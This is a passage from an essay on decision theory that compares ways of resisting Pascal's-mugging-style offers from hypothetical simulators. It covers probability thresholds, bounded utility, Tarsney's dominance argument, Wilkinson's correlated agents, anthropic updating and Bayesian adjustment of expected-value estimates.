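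Treating equally bad outcomes as one solves the problem only if a disaster is equally bad whenever it happens. If a later disaster is slightly less bad than an earlier one, then a disaster in each minute is a separate outcome, and an agent that ignores improbable outcomes ignores them all. Cutting off tails works much better in this case. The disasters are all at the bottom of the ranking, with the earliest ranked lowest, so the agent ignores only those in about the first five minutes.

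That assumes the agent makes one decision for the whole century. Kosonen reports that Isaacs raised a problem for thresholds when an agent makes a series of choices. Suppose an agent sends out ten million ships and can skip a cheap inspection of each. Each skipped inspection adds a 1 in 2 million chance of losing a planet. If the agent ignores probabilities below 1 in a million, it skips every inspection. It should then expect to lose five planets, and has more than a 99% chance of losing at least one.

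Smith and Monton reply that the agent should judge similar choices together. A policy of skipping every inspection carries a risk far above the threshold, so the agent should reject it. That answers the example, but the agent now has to decide which choices count as similar, which is as difficult as deciding how to divide up outcomes. Almost no risk is negligible if it groups choices broadly enough, and almost every risk is if it groups them narrowly enough.

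The normic theory of risk uses no numerical threshold. On this theory, a risk is small if it could come about only through something abnormal, which would need a special explanation. Critics object that many small risks can add up to a large one. Martin Smith (2026), in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk*, argues that reinterpreting the theory, particularly what counts as a maximal risk, can partly answer this objection. The theory's implications for the planet offer are unclear. A simulator who gives rewards sounds abnormal, but if almost all observers like us live in simulations, being in one is normal.

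### Paying to give up a choice

Kosonen also shows that an agent that cuts off tails can lose out through a series of trades. In a version of her example with planets, the threshold is 1% and the agent holds a ticket that depends on an event with a 2% chance. If the event doesn't happen, the agent gains one planet. If it does, a fair coin decides whether the agent gains one planet or loses a million. The overall chance of losing a million is 1%, so the agent ignores that loss and values the ticket at one planet.

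1. For a small fee, a dealer offers to replace the ticket with an identical one that the agent can't exchange later.
2. If the agent declines and the event happens, the dealer will offer to cancel the coin toss, leaving the agent with nothing gained or lost. The agent knows it would agree, because by then it would have a 50% chance of losing a million planets.
3. Declining therefore amounts to a 98% chance of one planet and a 2% chance of nothing. After cutting 1% from each end, the agent values this at 97/98 of a planet.
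4. One planet minus a small enough fee is worth more than that, so the agent pays.

The agent could have declined both offers, kept the original ticket and saved the fee. Instead, it paid for something it already had, and the only other change is that it can no longer avoid a terrible bet.

The agent might reply that it should judge the whole plan and then stick to it. It would keep the ticket, refuse to cancel the coin toss if the event happened, and pay no fee. Kosonen calls this untenable. The agent would be accepting a 50% chance of losing a million planets, for a 50% chance of gaining one, when it could cancel the toss and lose nothing. The loss could also be as large as we like, and its probability once the event has happened could be close to 1.

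An updateless agent also sticks to plans that look bad later, as when it pays in counterfactual mugging. But the policy of paying had a high expected value from the start, while this plan looks good at the start only because the agent is ignoring the million planets.

Kosonen points out that agents with unbounded utilities can also be exploited, because they violate versions of the same axiom that cover infinitely many outcomes. So being open to exploitation doesn't by itself count in favour of fanaticism.

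Cibinel (2023) raises a more general objection. He argues that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities, including tail discounting, leads either to verdicts much like the fanatic's or to circular preferences, and that letting the threshold vary with context doesn't help. If he is right, a threshold may still be a useful rule of thumb, but it can't be a complete theory of rational choice.

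### Putting a limit on value

An agent can instead count every probability in full and limit how much any outcome can be worth. The usual axioms of expected utility theory allow this. Tarsney (2019) points out in *Exceeding Expectations* that they require an agent that prefers more planets to maximise the expectation of some increasing function of the number of planets, but they don't determine which one. Kosonen adds that standard versions of the axioms require the function to be bounded.

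One simple bounded function is

u = V/(V + k),

where V is the number of real planets the agent ends up with. Utility is 0 with no planets and 1/2 with k planets, and it never reaches 1. If k is a million, a billion planets are worth 0.999 and a trillion are worth 0.999999. Making the promise a thousand times bigger therefore adds only about 0.1% to its value.

Suppose the agent owns N real planets if it is in base reality and none if it is in a simulation. Giving up a real planet then lowers its utility by about k/(N + k)², while the simulator's reward can raise it by at most 1. So the agent accepts even an enormous reward only if s is above roughly k/(N + k)². The table gives this minimum s for k = 1 million.

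| Planets the agent owns | To give up one planet | To give up all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 1 million | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 3 |
| 1 billion | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 2 |

An agent with a billion planets won't stake everything on a long shot, but it will still give up one planet for a one-in-a-trillion chance. The last of its billion planets is worth almost nothing to it, whereas a reward would be worth a great deal in a world where it had no planets at all. A limit on value therefore protects a rich agent from large sacrifices but not from small ones. (To resist threats like Yudkowsky's mugger, the agent also needs a limit on how bad things can be.)

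The limit has strange effects at ordinary probabilities too. With k = 1 million, the agent prefers 100 million planets for certain, worth 0.9901, to a 99% chance of 10^15 planets, worth just under 0.99. It turns down ten million times as many planets because of a 1% risk, which is the timidity that Beckstead and Thomas objected to. A larger k makes this timidity less noticeable but gives less protection against tiny probabilities. With k = 10^30, the agent takes the 99% chance, but if it had only one planet, it would give it up for little more than a 1 in 10^30 chance of a large enough reward.

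Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* describes a donor's choice between saving 1,000 lives for certain and funding research with a 10^-18 chance of producing 10^27 happy lives. The research has a million times the expected value. If we apply the same function to the number of lives gained, the donor prefers the certain 1,000 only if k is below about 10^21. Such a donor has to believe that adding 10^21 happy lives is more than half as good as adding any number could be. Some people will find that easier to accept than funding the research, but it isn't obviously true.

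Kosonen identifies a further problem. If the value of a population is the sum of everyone's welfare, an agent that caps the utility of that sum will sometimes choose an option that is better for nobody and worse for some. For example, suppose that 1,000 people have ten units of welfare each and that k is 1,000 units. A coin toss would give everybody either 25 units or none. The toss raises each person's expected welfare to 12.5 units, so they all want it if they go by expected welfare. The agent refuses, because 10,000 units for certain have a utility of 0.91 and the toss has an expected utility of 0.48.

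### Rejecting only dominated options

Tarsney's own proposal requires less of the agent, who may choose any option that no available alternative stochastically dominates. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some level. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if the same coin lands tails. The second dominates the first, even though the first pays more on heads, because both give an even chance of at least $1 but only the second gives any chance of $2.

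By itself, this rule permits too much. It allows an agent to choose a 51% chance of saving ten lives over a 50% chance of saving 1,000, because the first option is more likely to save at least one. Tarsney's main argument is that the rule becomes much stricter once we include background uncertainty, meaning the agent's uncertainty about how much value the world contains apart from its own choice.

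Suppose an act has a 50% chance of saving two lives and a 50% chance of causing one death. On its own, it doesn't dominate doing nothing, because it might make things worse. But suppose the agent cares about the total value in the world, measured in lives, and consider the chance that this total is at least x.

1. The act lifts the total to x if it succeeds and the rest of the world falls short of x by no more than two lives.
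2. The act drops the total below x if it fails and the rest of the world is above x by less than one life.
3. Success and failure are equally likely, but a shortfall of up to two lives covers twice as wide a range as a surplus of up to one.
4. If the agent's probability density for the rest of the world never changes by more than a factor of two within any span of three lives, the act makes every x more likely. It therefore dominates doing nothing.

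Tarsney proves a general version of this. If the agent's probabilities for extremely good and extremely bad backgrounds fall off no faster than exponentially, any option with a higher expected value dominates the alternative, provided the background is spread widely enough.

The spread doesn't have to be large for ordinary gambles. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that the value of the rest of the world lies within 500 lives of some central figure. An act has a 50% chance of causing one death and a smaller chance of saving two lives. Its expected value is positive if that smaller chance is above 25%, and the act is mandatory if the chance is above about 25.2%. If success would save 2,000 lives instead, the expected value is positive above 0.025%, but the act is mandatory only above 0.3%, which is twelve times higher.

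### Where the cut-off falls

The same calculation works for the planet offer. The table gives the values of s above which accepting has the higher expected value, and those above which Tarsney's rule requires it. With the narrow background, the agent is 95% sure that the rest of the world lies within 500 planets of the centre. With the wide background, the agent is 50% sure that the rest lies within a range a billion planets long.

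| V | Higher expected value | Mandatory, narrow background | Mandatory, wide background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 10^12 | 10^-12 | 0.6% | 1.4 × 10^-9 |

When the simulator promises a modest amount, the rule gives nearly the same answers as expected value. As the promised amount V becomes vast, the cut-off probability below which the agent may refuse stops falling. It levels off at roughly the amount the agent gives up divided by the length of the range that the agent is 50% sure contains the background. Below this cut-off, the agent may refuse however much the simulator promises.

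Tarsney thinks this range is at least a billion lives long for someone who cares about all the value in the universe. The cut-off for giving up one certain life is then probably no higher than about one in a billion. He considers a 10^-30 chance of enabling 10^52 future lives (Bostrom's figure). Its expected value is 10^22 lives, but turning it down to save one life for certain is permissible.

The true range may be far longer, because nobody knows of an upper limit on the size of the universe, and one prior that cosmologists use gives a lot of probability to enormous sizes. Even a slight suspicion that extreme backgrounds are this likely gives an agent's overall distribution a heavy tail, because averaging over several distributions preserves the heaviest tails among them.

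The cut-off falls as an agent becomes more uncertain about how much value the rest of the universe contains, as in Wilkinson's argument about the distant past. If that uncertainty spans a range of 10^30 planets, the agent has to give up a planet for a 10^-29 chance of a large enough reward. Such results don't trouble Tarsney. He thinks the case for avoiding dominated options is much stronger than our intuitions about unlikely gambles, and he would conclude that we had found a good reason to take some of these gambles. But an agent that would refuse such a gamble if it knew how much value the rest of the universe contains is still open to Wilkinson's Indology objection.

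Two of Tarsney's assumptions are doubtful for the planet offer. One is that the background could be extremely bad as well as good. An agent that counts only planets can't end up with fewer than zero. Giving up a real planet lowers its chance of reaching even the lowest totals, and no reward elsewhere makes up for that, so accepting never dominates refusing. The figures in the table therefore apply only to an agent that counts some planets as bad.

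The other assumption is that the background is independent of the outcome of the agent's option. But a simulator that can give away a trillion planets probably lives in a universe with a great many planets. The reward would then come mostly in worlds where the total is already high, and the loss mostly in worlds where it is lower. Dominance requires that accepting improve the chance of reaching the lower totals, and this pattern makes that harder.

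Tarsney's rule also permits the agent to accept gambles below the cut-off, so a fanatic can give up planet after planet for chances of 10^-30 without breaking the rule. Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, finds it absurd to say that one option is rationally better than another only if it dominates, and recommends dominance as a backup for when expected values fail, as they do for St Petersburg gambles. But an agent that uses dominance only as a backup still has to choose by expected value when V is finite, so it will give up the planet if V is large enough.

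## Whether many copies turn a long shot into a safe bet

Thresholds and limits on value protect an agent that makes one choice and gets one result. But in a large universe, an evidential reasoner's choice is evidence that many similar agents elsewhere choose the same way. A gamble that almost always fails for one agent succeeds at a predictable rate across a vast number of them. Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, argues that risk aversion has no practical effect on such a reasoner's moral choices.

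### Choosing for everyone who reasons alike

Suppose you can rescue one drowning person for certain, or spin a roulette wheel that gives you a 1 in 37 chance of rescuing 38 people and otherwise saves nobody. The wheel saves slightly more people on average, 38/37 or about 1.03, but a cautious agent prefers the certain rescue. If its utility is the square root of the number of lives saved, its expected utility is 1 for the certain rescue and about 0.17 for the wheel.

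Wilkinson argues that an evidential reasoner should still choose the wheel:

1. A large universe contains many agents who face choices with similar stakes and odds. If you choose the wheel, you should expect more of them to choose it too.
2. An impartial agent counts distant lives as much as nearby ones and adds them all up.
3. You are therefore choosing, in effect, between n certain rescues and n spins.
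4. By the law of large numbers, the average result per spin approaches 38/37 as n grows. With enough spins, the wheel almost certainly saves more people.

The square-root agent already prefers the wheel at 1,000 repetitions. Wilkinson suggests that 1,000 is also enough for an agent that squares probabilities, as in Buchak's theory, but that agent would value 1,000 spins at only about 917 lives. It needs about 17,000 repetitions to prefer the wheel.

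Monton's objection to expected value was that nobody lives long enough for bets to average out. With many copies, the repetitions happen in different places instead of one after another. This matters because Wilkinson (2021) concludes in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* that the usual arguments from a long series of choices don't defeat risk aversion.

Even a weak correlation between agents can matter when there are many of them. If 10^18 agents face the same choice and yours raises each one's probability of choosing the same way by a millionth, you should expect 10^12 more of them to do so. Agents that tend to do the opposite of what you do reduce this number. Wilkinson expects them to be a minority, since most people you know aren't like that and it would be surprising if most strangers were.

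A critic could say that the evidence comes from your desires, which you know before you choose, so the choice adds no evidence. Wilkinson answers that similar agents also respond to their desires in similar ways, and that you learn how you respond only by choosing.

None of this persuades a causal decision theorist, who takes the other agents' choices as fixed and still faces a single long shot. It may persuade someone who is unsure whether causal or evidential decision theory is right. MacAskill and colleagues (2021) argue in *The evidentialist's wager* that an altruist should hedge between the two. Correlated agents raise the stakes if the evidential theory is right, so the altruist should follow it even while finding the causal theory significantly more likely. They assume that the altruist's credences in the two theories aren't very different. Without that assumption, the wager could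 itself become a long shot, because it could depend on a tiny credence in evidential decision theory.

### A trillion long shots

Suppose 10^12 correlated agents each give up one planet for a 10^-9 chance of 10^10 planets, and their chances are independent. Each agent's expected return is ten planets, but it will almost certainly receive none. Across all of them, the expected number of successes is 10^12 × 10^-9 = 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 32. Together they give up 10^12 planets and receive about 10^13. They need only 100 successes to break even, and the chance of getting fewer is below 1 in 10^290.

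An agent that ignores probabilities below some threshold still accepts this gamble if it applies the threshold to the total number of successes. If it cuts one in a million from each end of the distribution, the remaining outcomes range from about 850 to 1,150 successes. It would refuse if it applied the threshold to its own chance alone, but an impartial agent has no reason to single out its own planet.

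The number of choosers has to be well above 1/s. The table shows what happens when s is 10^-9.

| Correlated choosers | Expected successes | Chance that nobody succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-9 | 99.9999999% |
| 1 million | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| 1 billion | 1 | 37% |
| 10 billion | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 trillion | 1,000 | 10^-434 |

If s is 10^-30, even a trillion choosers will almost certainly all fail.

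Some risk-averse agents would also keep choosing certain rescues with any finite number of copies. Take an agent with utility 1 − 2^-v, where v is the number of lives saved. Its utility can't exceed 1. Each certain rescue halves the remaining distance to that limit, whereas a spin reduces it by less than 3% on average. After n rounds, the expected distance is 0.5^n for certain rescues and about 0.973^n for spins, so this agent never prefers the wheel. Wilkinson acknowledges such exceptions, along with rules that give special weight to complete certainty and cases where both options have exactly the same expected value.

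By contrast, an agent with the bounded function V/(V + k) from the previous section prefers the wheel once n is large enough. As n grows, the utility still to be gained shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, while the chance of a very bad run of spins shrinks exponentially.

Wilkinson removes every exception except exact ties by supposing that the universe is infinite, as several leading cosmological theories imply. It would then contain infinitely many correlated choosers, and both options would save infinitely many lives. To compare the options, he picks any point in space and time, adds up the difference in value between the two resulting worlds within some distance of that point, and lets the distance grow. If one world eventually stays ahead, whatever the starting point, that world is better.

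By this test, the option with the higher expected value produces the better world with probability 1. The agent is then choosing between a better world and a worse one, and no attitude to risk can justify choosing the worse one. If the two expected values are equal, neither world is better, because neither stays ahead of the other.

Nobody knows whether the universe is infinite. Wilkinson thinks a probability of 0.01 or even 0.001 is enough, because that chance of an infinite gain outweighs any finite loss. He admits that an agent can avoid this conclusion by having bounded utility or by ignoring probabilities of that size, but thinks either would lead to bizarre choices elsewhere. The argument is convincing if an infinite universe is as likely as not. At 0.001, it relies on a small chance of an infinite gain outweighing almost everything else, which is the kind of reasoning that someone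 who rejects fanaticism already doubts.

### When every copy wins or loses together

The averaging works only if the agents' results are at least partly independent. Suppose instead that 10^-9 is the probability that rewarding simulators exist at all, and that every agent gets its reward if they do. Then all 10^12 agents succeed with probability 10^-9, and otherwise none does. The expected number of successes is still 1,000, but the standard deviation is about 32 million, compared with about 32 if the results were independent.

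Wilkinson considers a milder case, in which one agent's result is some evidence about the others'. In his example, one option saves a life for certain, and the other has a 50% chance of saving three. If the risky option succeeds here, it may be a good strategy elsewhere too. He cites Bernstein's 1927 theorem that the average still approaches the expected value if each gamble has a limited variance and the correlation between results fades to zero as agents get further apart.

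He thinks both conditions hold in practice, since results are less correlated the further apart they are. This is plausible for accidents of weather or timing. But if the 50% reflects the agent's doubt about whether a medicine works at all, then either every agent that uses it saves three people or none does, however far apart they are. Whether rewarding simulators exist is the same kind of fact. The limit on variance can also fail, because an agent that considers every possible size of V may face something like a St Petersburg gamble.

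Most real gambles combine the two kinds of uncertainty. Let a be the probability of some shared fact, and b each agent's independent chance of success if that fact holds, so that s = a × b. Having many copies averages out the uncertainty from b but not the uncertainty from a. In each row of the next table, s is 10^-9, so the expected number of successes among 10^12 choosers is 1,000.

| Shared probability a | Independent chance b | What happens |
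|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-9 | About 1,000 agents succeed |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10^-6 | A 1 in 1,000 chance that about a million succeed; otherwise none |
| 10^-8 | 1 in 10 | A 1 in 100 million chance that about 100 billion succeed; otherwise none |
| 10^-9 | 1 | A 1 in a billion chance that all succeed; otherwise none |

An agent that uses Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 has to take the top two rows seriously and can ignore the bottom two, even though s is the same in all four. With enough copies, the threshold applies to a.

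### Sorting the factors in the planet offer

Wilkinson doesn't discuss simulators. The sorting below extends his argument to the planet offer and is not a result from the literature.

| Factor | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether physics allows simulations that agents can't tell from reality | Shared | The same laws hold for every agent in the universe |
| Whether simulated copies have as much measure as ordinary ones | Shared | This is a question of principle with one answer |
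| Whether advanced civilisations have a general reason not to reward simulated agents | Shared | The reason would apply to all of them |
| What simulators want | Both | They may have common tendencies as well as individual tastes |
| Whether a civilisation survives and can run simulations | Both | The difficulty is common, but local accidents also matter |
| Whether a simulator picks this agent to run | Mostly independent | Different simulators choose separately |

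Soares drew the same distinction between two kinds of uncertainty when he said that a 20% chance of building an aligned AI needn't mean success in 20% of branches. To the extent that the uncertainty is shared across branches, making the same attempt in more of them doesn't raise the chance that at least one succeeds.

The size of a depends on why s is small. If the agent knows that one agent in a billion gets a reward, its own chance is tiny, but a trillion copies can rely on about a thousand rewards between them. If it instead thinks there is only a one-in-a-billion chance that anybody ever gets a reward, the copies don't help. The muggings are mostly of this second kind. A Matrix Lord is improbable because the whole story about him is strange, and it is equally strange for every copy that hears it. Correlated copies therefore help most with offers from simulators that are rare but fairly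 well understood, and least with the offers that have the largest V.

### Whether s is a probability or an amount

A fact shared by every agent in one universe may vary between universes. If, as Tegmark hypothesizes, all mathematical structures exist, some universes have laws that allow convincing simulations and others don't. Rewarding simulators would then certainly exist, and s would measure how much of reality they make up.

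*What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, a post by Dai, sets out four things a probability could be:

- a belief about which possible world is the only real one;
- a belief about which of many real worlds you are in;
- the degree to which a world is real, which is its measure;
- how much you care about a world, when all of them are real.

Dai finds something arbitrary in each. A prior should express total ignorance, since the agent has observed nothing yet, but any particular prior already contains information. The universal prior, for example, depends on which idealised computer runs the programs. He leans towards reading probabilities as how much an agent cares, because values are allowed to be arbitrary and because he thinks this reading fits updateless decision theory well.

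Suppose s is 10^-12. If only one world is real, an agent that accepts the planet offer will almost certainly lose a planet. If all the worlds are real, a trillionth of the agents in its position (by measure) receive V planets each, and nearly all the others lose one. An agent that ignored the trillionth would be like a health ministry that ignored a disease because it affects only one person in a million. A rule for ignoring improbable outcomes doesn't justify neglecting these patients, because they certainly exist. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* quotes Soares describing his own situation in these terms: "there's some degree to which we're in a simulation".

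After this change, an agent can still hold that no single world is worth more than a fixed limit, and the calculations for bounded utility then give the same results as before. Risk aversion could return as a preference for spreading value evenly over worlds. But if value has no limit, the sums in de Blanc's theorem are just as hard to make converge when the weights are amounts rather than probabilities, and the agent can no longer shorten them by ignoring outcomes below a probability threshold.

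Some facts remain shared even if every possible world exists. Mathematical truths are the same everywhere, and so, presumably, is the right decision theory. Tegmark's hypothesis is also true or false for everybody. Suppose an agent gives it a 10% chance, ignores s if only one world is real, and values a planet equally whether or not the hypothesis is true. Accepting the planet offer then means giving up about one planet for an expected gain of 0.1 × s × V, so the agent should accept if s × V is above about 10. Its threshold makes the required s × V ten times higher but doesn't rule out accepting the offer.

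In the comments on Dai's post, one reader asked why someone who could choose what to care about wouldn't care only about worlds where everything goes well. Dai replied that people do care about other worlds. He asked whether the reader, if shown proof that all possible worlds are real, would spend all his money on lottery tickets. If not, the reader already seems to care more about simple worlds.

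This answers the worry about wishful thinking, but it also shows that the caring interpretation can settle little. If an agent cares very little about worlds with generous simulators, its s is small because of its preferences, and nobody can show that it has made a factual mistake.

### Caring only about the one real world

Anthony DiGiovanni holds that only one possible world is real and that probabilities are beliefs about which one it is. In *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024), he defends an evidential reasoner that also updates on its own existence and position. One rule for such updating, the self-indication assumption, favours a world in proportion to how many observers in it have the agent's evidence.

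Critics say this counts the copies twice. In their example, a woman called Beauty is offered a bet on Sunday that wins $15 if a fair coin lands heads and loses $15 if it lands tails. She then goes to sleep and wakes once if the coin landed heads or twice if it landed tails. She can't tell which awakening it is. Each time she wakes, she can take a second bet that loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails.

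Under the self-indication assumption, she assigns tails a probability of 2/3 when she wakes. As an evidential reasoner, she knows that if the coin landed tails, she will take the bet on both days and win $10 in total. The second bet is worth 2/3 × $10 − 1/3 × $20 = $0, and a few extra cents make both bets attractive. But if she takes both, she loses about $5 whichever way the coin lands.

The same double count affects the planet offer. Matolcsi's winners, with a share w of the measure, influence an AI if w × T > 1 − w, however many simulations n each of them divides its total reward T among. An agent that reasons like Beauty finds itself n times more likely to be in a winner's world, and also credits its choice with the rewards of all n copies. Its condition is

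w × n × T > 1 − w.

If w is 1/1,000 and a winner offers 500 planets to a single copy, the left side is 0.5 and the agent refuses. If the winner divides the same 500 planets among ten copies, the left side is 5 and the agent accepts. A simulator could therefore gain as much influence as it liked by running more copies, without offering more planets. An updateless agent avoids this because it chooses its policy before it updates.

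DiGiovanni accepts both counts. He says Beauty should commit on Sunday to refusing the second bet, if she can. If she can't, she should act on what she believes when she wakes, because the world where the coin landed the other way "simply doesn't exist". He takes the same view of counterfactual mugging.

Dai replied in the comments that agents often expect their later selves to act against their present wishes. Those that can will therefore make themselves updateless, he argued, and most agents at most moments will descend from ones that did. He thought it would be strange if updating were correct and hardly any agents did it. DiGiovanni answered that those agents don't update because their predecessors bound them, but that nobody has bound him and he simply doesn't "care about counterfactual worlds."

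Dai then asked which prior an agent should return to. DiGiovanni might resolve to become updateless one day, using his 2024 beliefs as his prior. When that day came, he could just as well decide that his fifteen-year-old self would have made the same resolution if he had known about it, and use that self's beliefs instead. DiGiovanni saw nothing to correct, because a plan that looks mistaken to some hypothetical earlier self needn't be mistaken for him now. His answer is consistent, but it doesn't give someone who wants to keep updating a reason to stop, or someone who has stopped a reason to resume.

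A later exchange in *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform* suggests where the difference comes from. DiGiovanni asked why so many people think of themselves as algorithms when they discuss decision theory. Dai replied that an AI that knows its own code could define the consequences of a choice as whatever follows logically from the code producing that output. He said he didn't know how to apply this to humans, who don't know their own code, and that Tegmark's hypothesis still influenced him strongly. DiGiovanni was "pretty unconvinced" by the hypothesis, and thinks algorithms are abstractions for describing physical processes. An algorithm can run in many possible worlds, which makes it natural to care about all of them, whereas a physical agent is in only one.

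DiGiovanni's view doesn't protect an evidential reasoner from Wilkinson's argument, because the one real world may still be infinite. Independent long shots average out in an infinite world just as they would across many worlds. But simulators that offer rewards either exist in the real world or don't, and an agent that puts the chance that they do at 10^-12 can still use a probability threshold to ignore it. DiGiovanni probably wouldn't ignore it, since he finds maximising expected value compelling even for a choice that an agent makes only once.

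## What an agent with limited computation should do

Most of the calculations so far assume the agent knows s. An agent with limited computing power and time has only a rough estimate of s and of what a simulator would give in return. It may also have to choose before working out whether acausal trade makes sense at all.

### The optimizer's curse

An agent that always picks the option with the highest estimated value will usually get less than it expected, even if its estimates are right on average. If 100 options are each worth exactly one planet, and the agent's estimates have a standard error of one planet, the highest estimate will average about 3.5 planets, but the agent will get only one. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

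The problem is worse when some estimates are less reliable than others. If an agent adds 100 speculative options, each also worth one planet but estimated with a standard error of ten planets, the highest estimate averages about 26 planets and almost always belongs to a speculative option. An agent that imagines many possible simulators and acts on the one that seems to offer the most chooses in the same way.

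Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a correction in its post *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) points out that he was addressing much the same problem as the optimizer's curse, though he didn't name it. His Bayesian adjustment treats an estimate as a noisy measurement and combines it with a prior about how good such options usually are. The noisier the measurement, the closer the result stays to the prior.

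Suppose the agent's prior for the value of an offer, in planets, is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If its estimate is V and the standard error is σ, the adjusted value is V/(1 + σ²). When the standard error is as large as the estimate itself, this becomes

V/(1 + V²).

An estimate of ten planets shrinks to 10/101, or about 0.1, and an estimate of 1,000 planets shrinks to about 0.001. The adjusted value peaks at half a planet when V = 1 and falls as the claim gets bigger, so an agent with this prior would never give up a planet on such evidence. Karnofsky offered the adjustment as a solution to Pascal's mugging in his LessWrong copy of the post.

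The adjusted value falls only because the standard error grows quickly with the size of the claim. If the standard error were the square root of V, the adjusted value would level off at one planet. If the standard error grew more slowly than that, larger claims would have higher adjusted values.

### When the adjustment fails

A normal prior makes extreme values almost impossible. With the prior above, the chance that an offer is worth more than ten planets is about 10^-23, and the chance that it is worth more than 1,000 is below 10^-217,000. Suppose the agent then measures an offer's value at 1,000 planets, with a standard error of one. The formula gives an estimate of 500 planets, which is 500 standard errors below the measurement. An agent that saw such a result should conclude that its prior was wrong.

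*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* replied to Karnofsky in defense of charities that try to prevent human extinction. One objection in the debate was that his prior would lead people to ignore even strong evidence for such a charity. The prior would also imply that humanity has no long and prosperous future ahead. If humanity did have such a future, some way of protecting it would be worth vastly more than an ordinary charity, which the prior rules out. Karnofsky agreed that a vast possible gain doesn't by itself disqualify an option.

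A heavy-tailed prior, which gives extreme values far more probability, can undo the adjustment. Suppose, for simplicity, that an offer is worth either the V planets promised or nothing. An estimate of V with a standard error of V is then only 1.65 times as likely if the offer is genuine as if it is worthless, so the adjusted value depends almost entirely on the prior. The table gives the adjusted value in planets.

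| Prior | V = 10 | V = 1,000 | V = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Chance that the offer is genuine is 1/V² | 0.16 | 0.0016 | 0.0000016 |
| Chance is 1/V | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Chance is 1/√V | 4.3 | 51 | 1,650 |

The third row behaves like the leverage penalty. With the universal prior, the chance falls even more slowly than in the last row whenever V is huge but easy to describe. As before, even a small doubt about the prior causes trouble. With a credence of 0.1% in the last row, a promise of a million planets is worth about 1.6.

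Karnofsky's method works well for charities because people have evaluated many of them and know roughly how much good they do. But nobody has a record of simulators' offers from which to build a prior. The agent can still discount speculative options to correct for its habit of overrating them, though a simulator can cancel a millionfold discount by promising a million times more.

GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* describes a less formal safeguard, which is for an agent to hesitate more when it is less sure of the reasoning behind an action, even if its final probability is the same. An agent might put s at 10^-6 because it has seen one simulator in a million keep its side of the trade, or because that number seemed about right. The guess is a much worse reason to give up a planet, although both give the same expected value.

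### Learning which promises to trust

An agent that can't calculate what an offer is worth may be able to learn which sources of advice are reliable. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) works out what it would mean to do this rationally.

Standard decision theory assumes that an agent knows everything that follows logically from what it knows. Suppose an agent must choose between a guaranteed reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to the 10^100th binary digit of π, which is either 0 or 1. The standard advice is to work out the digit, which is almost certainly beyond any real computer. An agent that can't predict the digit better than chance should take the 0.6.

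The assumption can even lead to contradictions when an offer refers to the agent itself. Suppose one option pays 0.5, and the other pays 1 if the agent's own program picks the first option and 0 otherwise. An all-knowing agent that always picks the better option would know its choice in advance, but whichever option it picked, the other would pay more.

Oesterheld and colleagues instead consider an agent that faces an endless series of decisions and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each. It has a list of hypotheses, which are simple programs for giving advice. The agent has to meet these conditions:

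1. For each decision, every hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward.
2. The agent picks an option and makes its own estimate of the reward. In the long run, its estimates must not be higher on average than the rewards it gets.
3. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent has to keep testing it by doing what it recommends.
4. After each test, the agent adds the reward minus the promise to that hypothesis's record. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if this record falls without limit.

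Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a known amount and a bet on a remote digit of π. One hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. The bets pay 0.5 on average, so the hypothesis's record rises with testing, and the agent eventually has to stop rejecting it. The agent's estimates must then be at least 0.49, and since it isn't allowed to overestimate, it must earn at least that much. With similar hypotheses that promise amounts ever closer to 0.5, the agent learns to bet when the known amount is below 0.5 and to take the known amount when it is above.

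An agent can meet the conditions by holding an auction before each decision. Every hypothesis has some wealth and can't bid more than it has. The highest bidder determines what the agent does, pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that bids 0.9 and receives 0.5 loses 0.4 each time, so it soon runs out of wealth.

Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance in each round, for example 1/n in round n for the first one on the list. These allowances add up to infinity, so even a hypothesis with a terrible record eventually gets another chance, though such chances become rare. If the first hypothesis never delivers anything and another reliably delivers 0.5, the agent tests the first one fewer than 30 times in the first million rounds.

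Agents of this kind learn to take only one box in Newcomb's problem because doing so earns a higher reward. Two of them can also learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, although each tries only to maximise its reward in the current round. The theory also allows many other outcomes, as long as each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself.

### Promises that nobody can test

Applying this theory to simulators goes beyond the paper. Suppose one hypothesis recommends giving up a planet and promises a reward from a simulator. On the simulation route, the agent could in principle test this, because it might see the reward arrive. But if s is 10^-12, a billion tests have only a 0.1% chance of producing even one success, and the agent loses a planet in each test if it is real. The theory's guarantees hold only in the limit of infinitely many decisions, and an agent has only finitely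 many planets to give up.

On the prediction route, the reward stays on the other side of the causal boundary, so the agent never observes it. If the agent counts only observed rewards, every test looks like a failure, and it learns to ignore all distant partners, including those that do help. If it also counts rewards it will never see, it has no way to find out how much to record, so the theory gives it no reason to accept or reject the hypothesis.

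A good record on other questions is not enough to justify trusting a hypothesis about simulators. Two hypotheses can have the same record because they lead to identical, excellent decisions wherever the agent can check the results, yet lead to opposite decisions about simulators. To prefer one, the agent needs a further principle, such as favoring the simpler program, and that brings back the disputes about priors.

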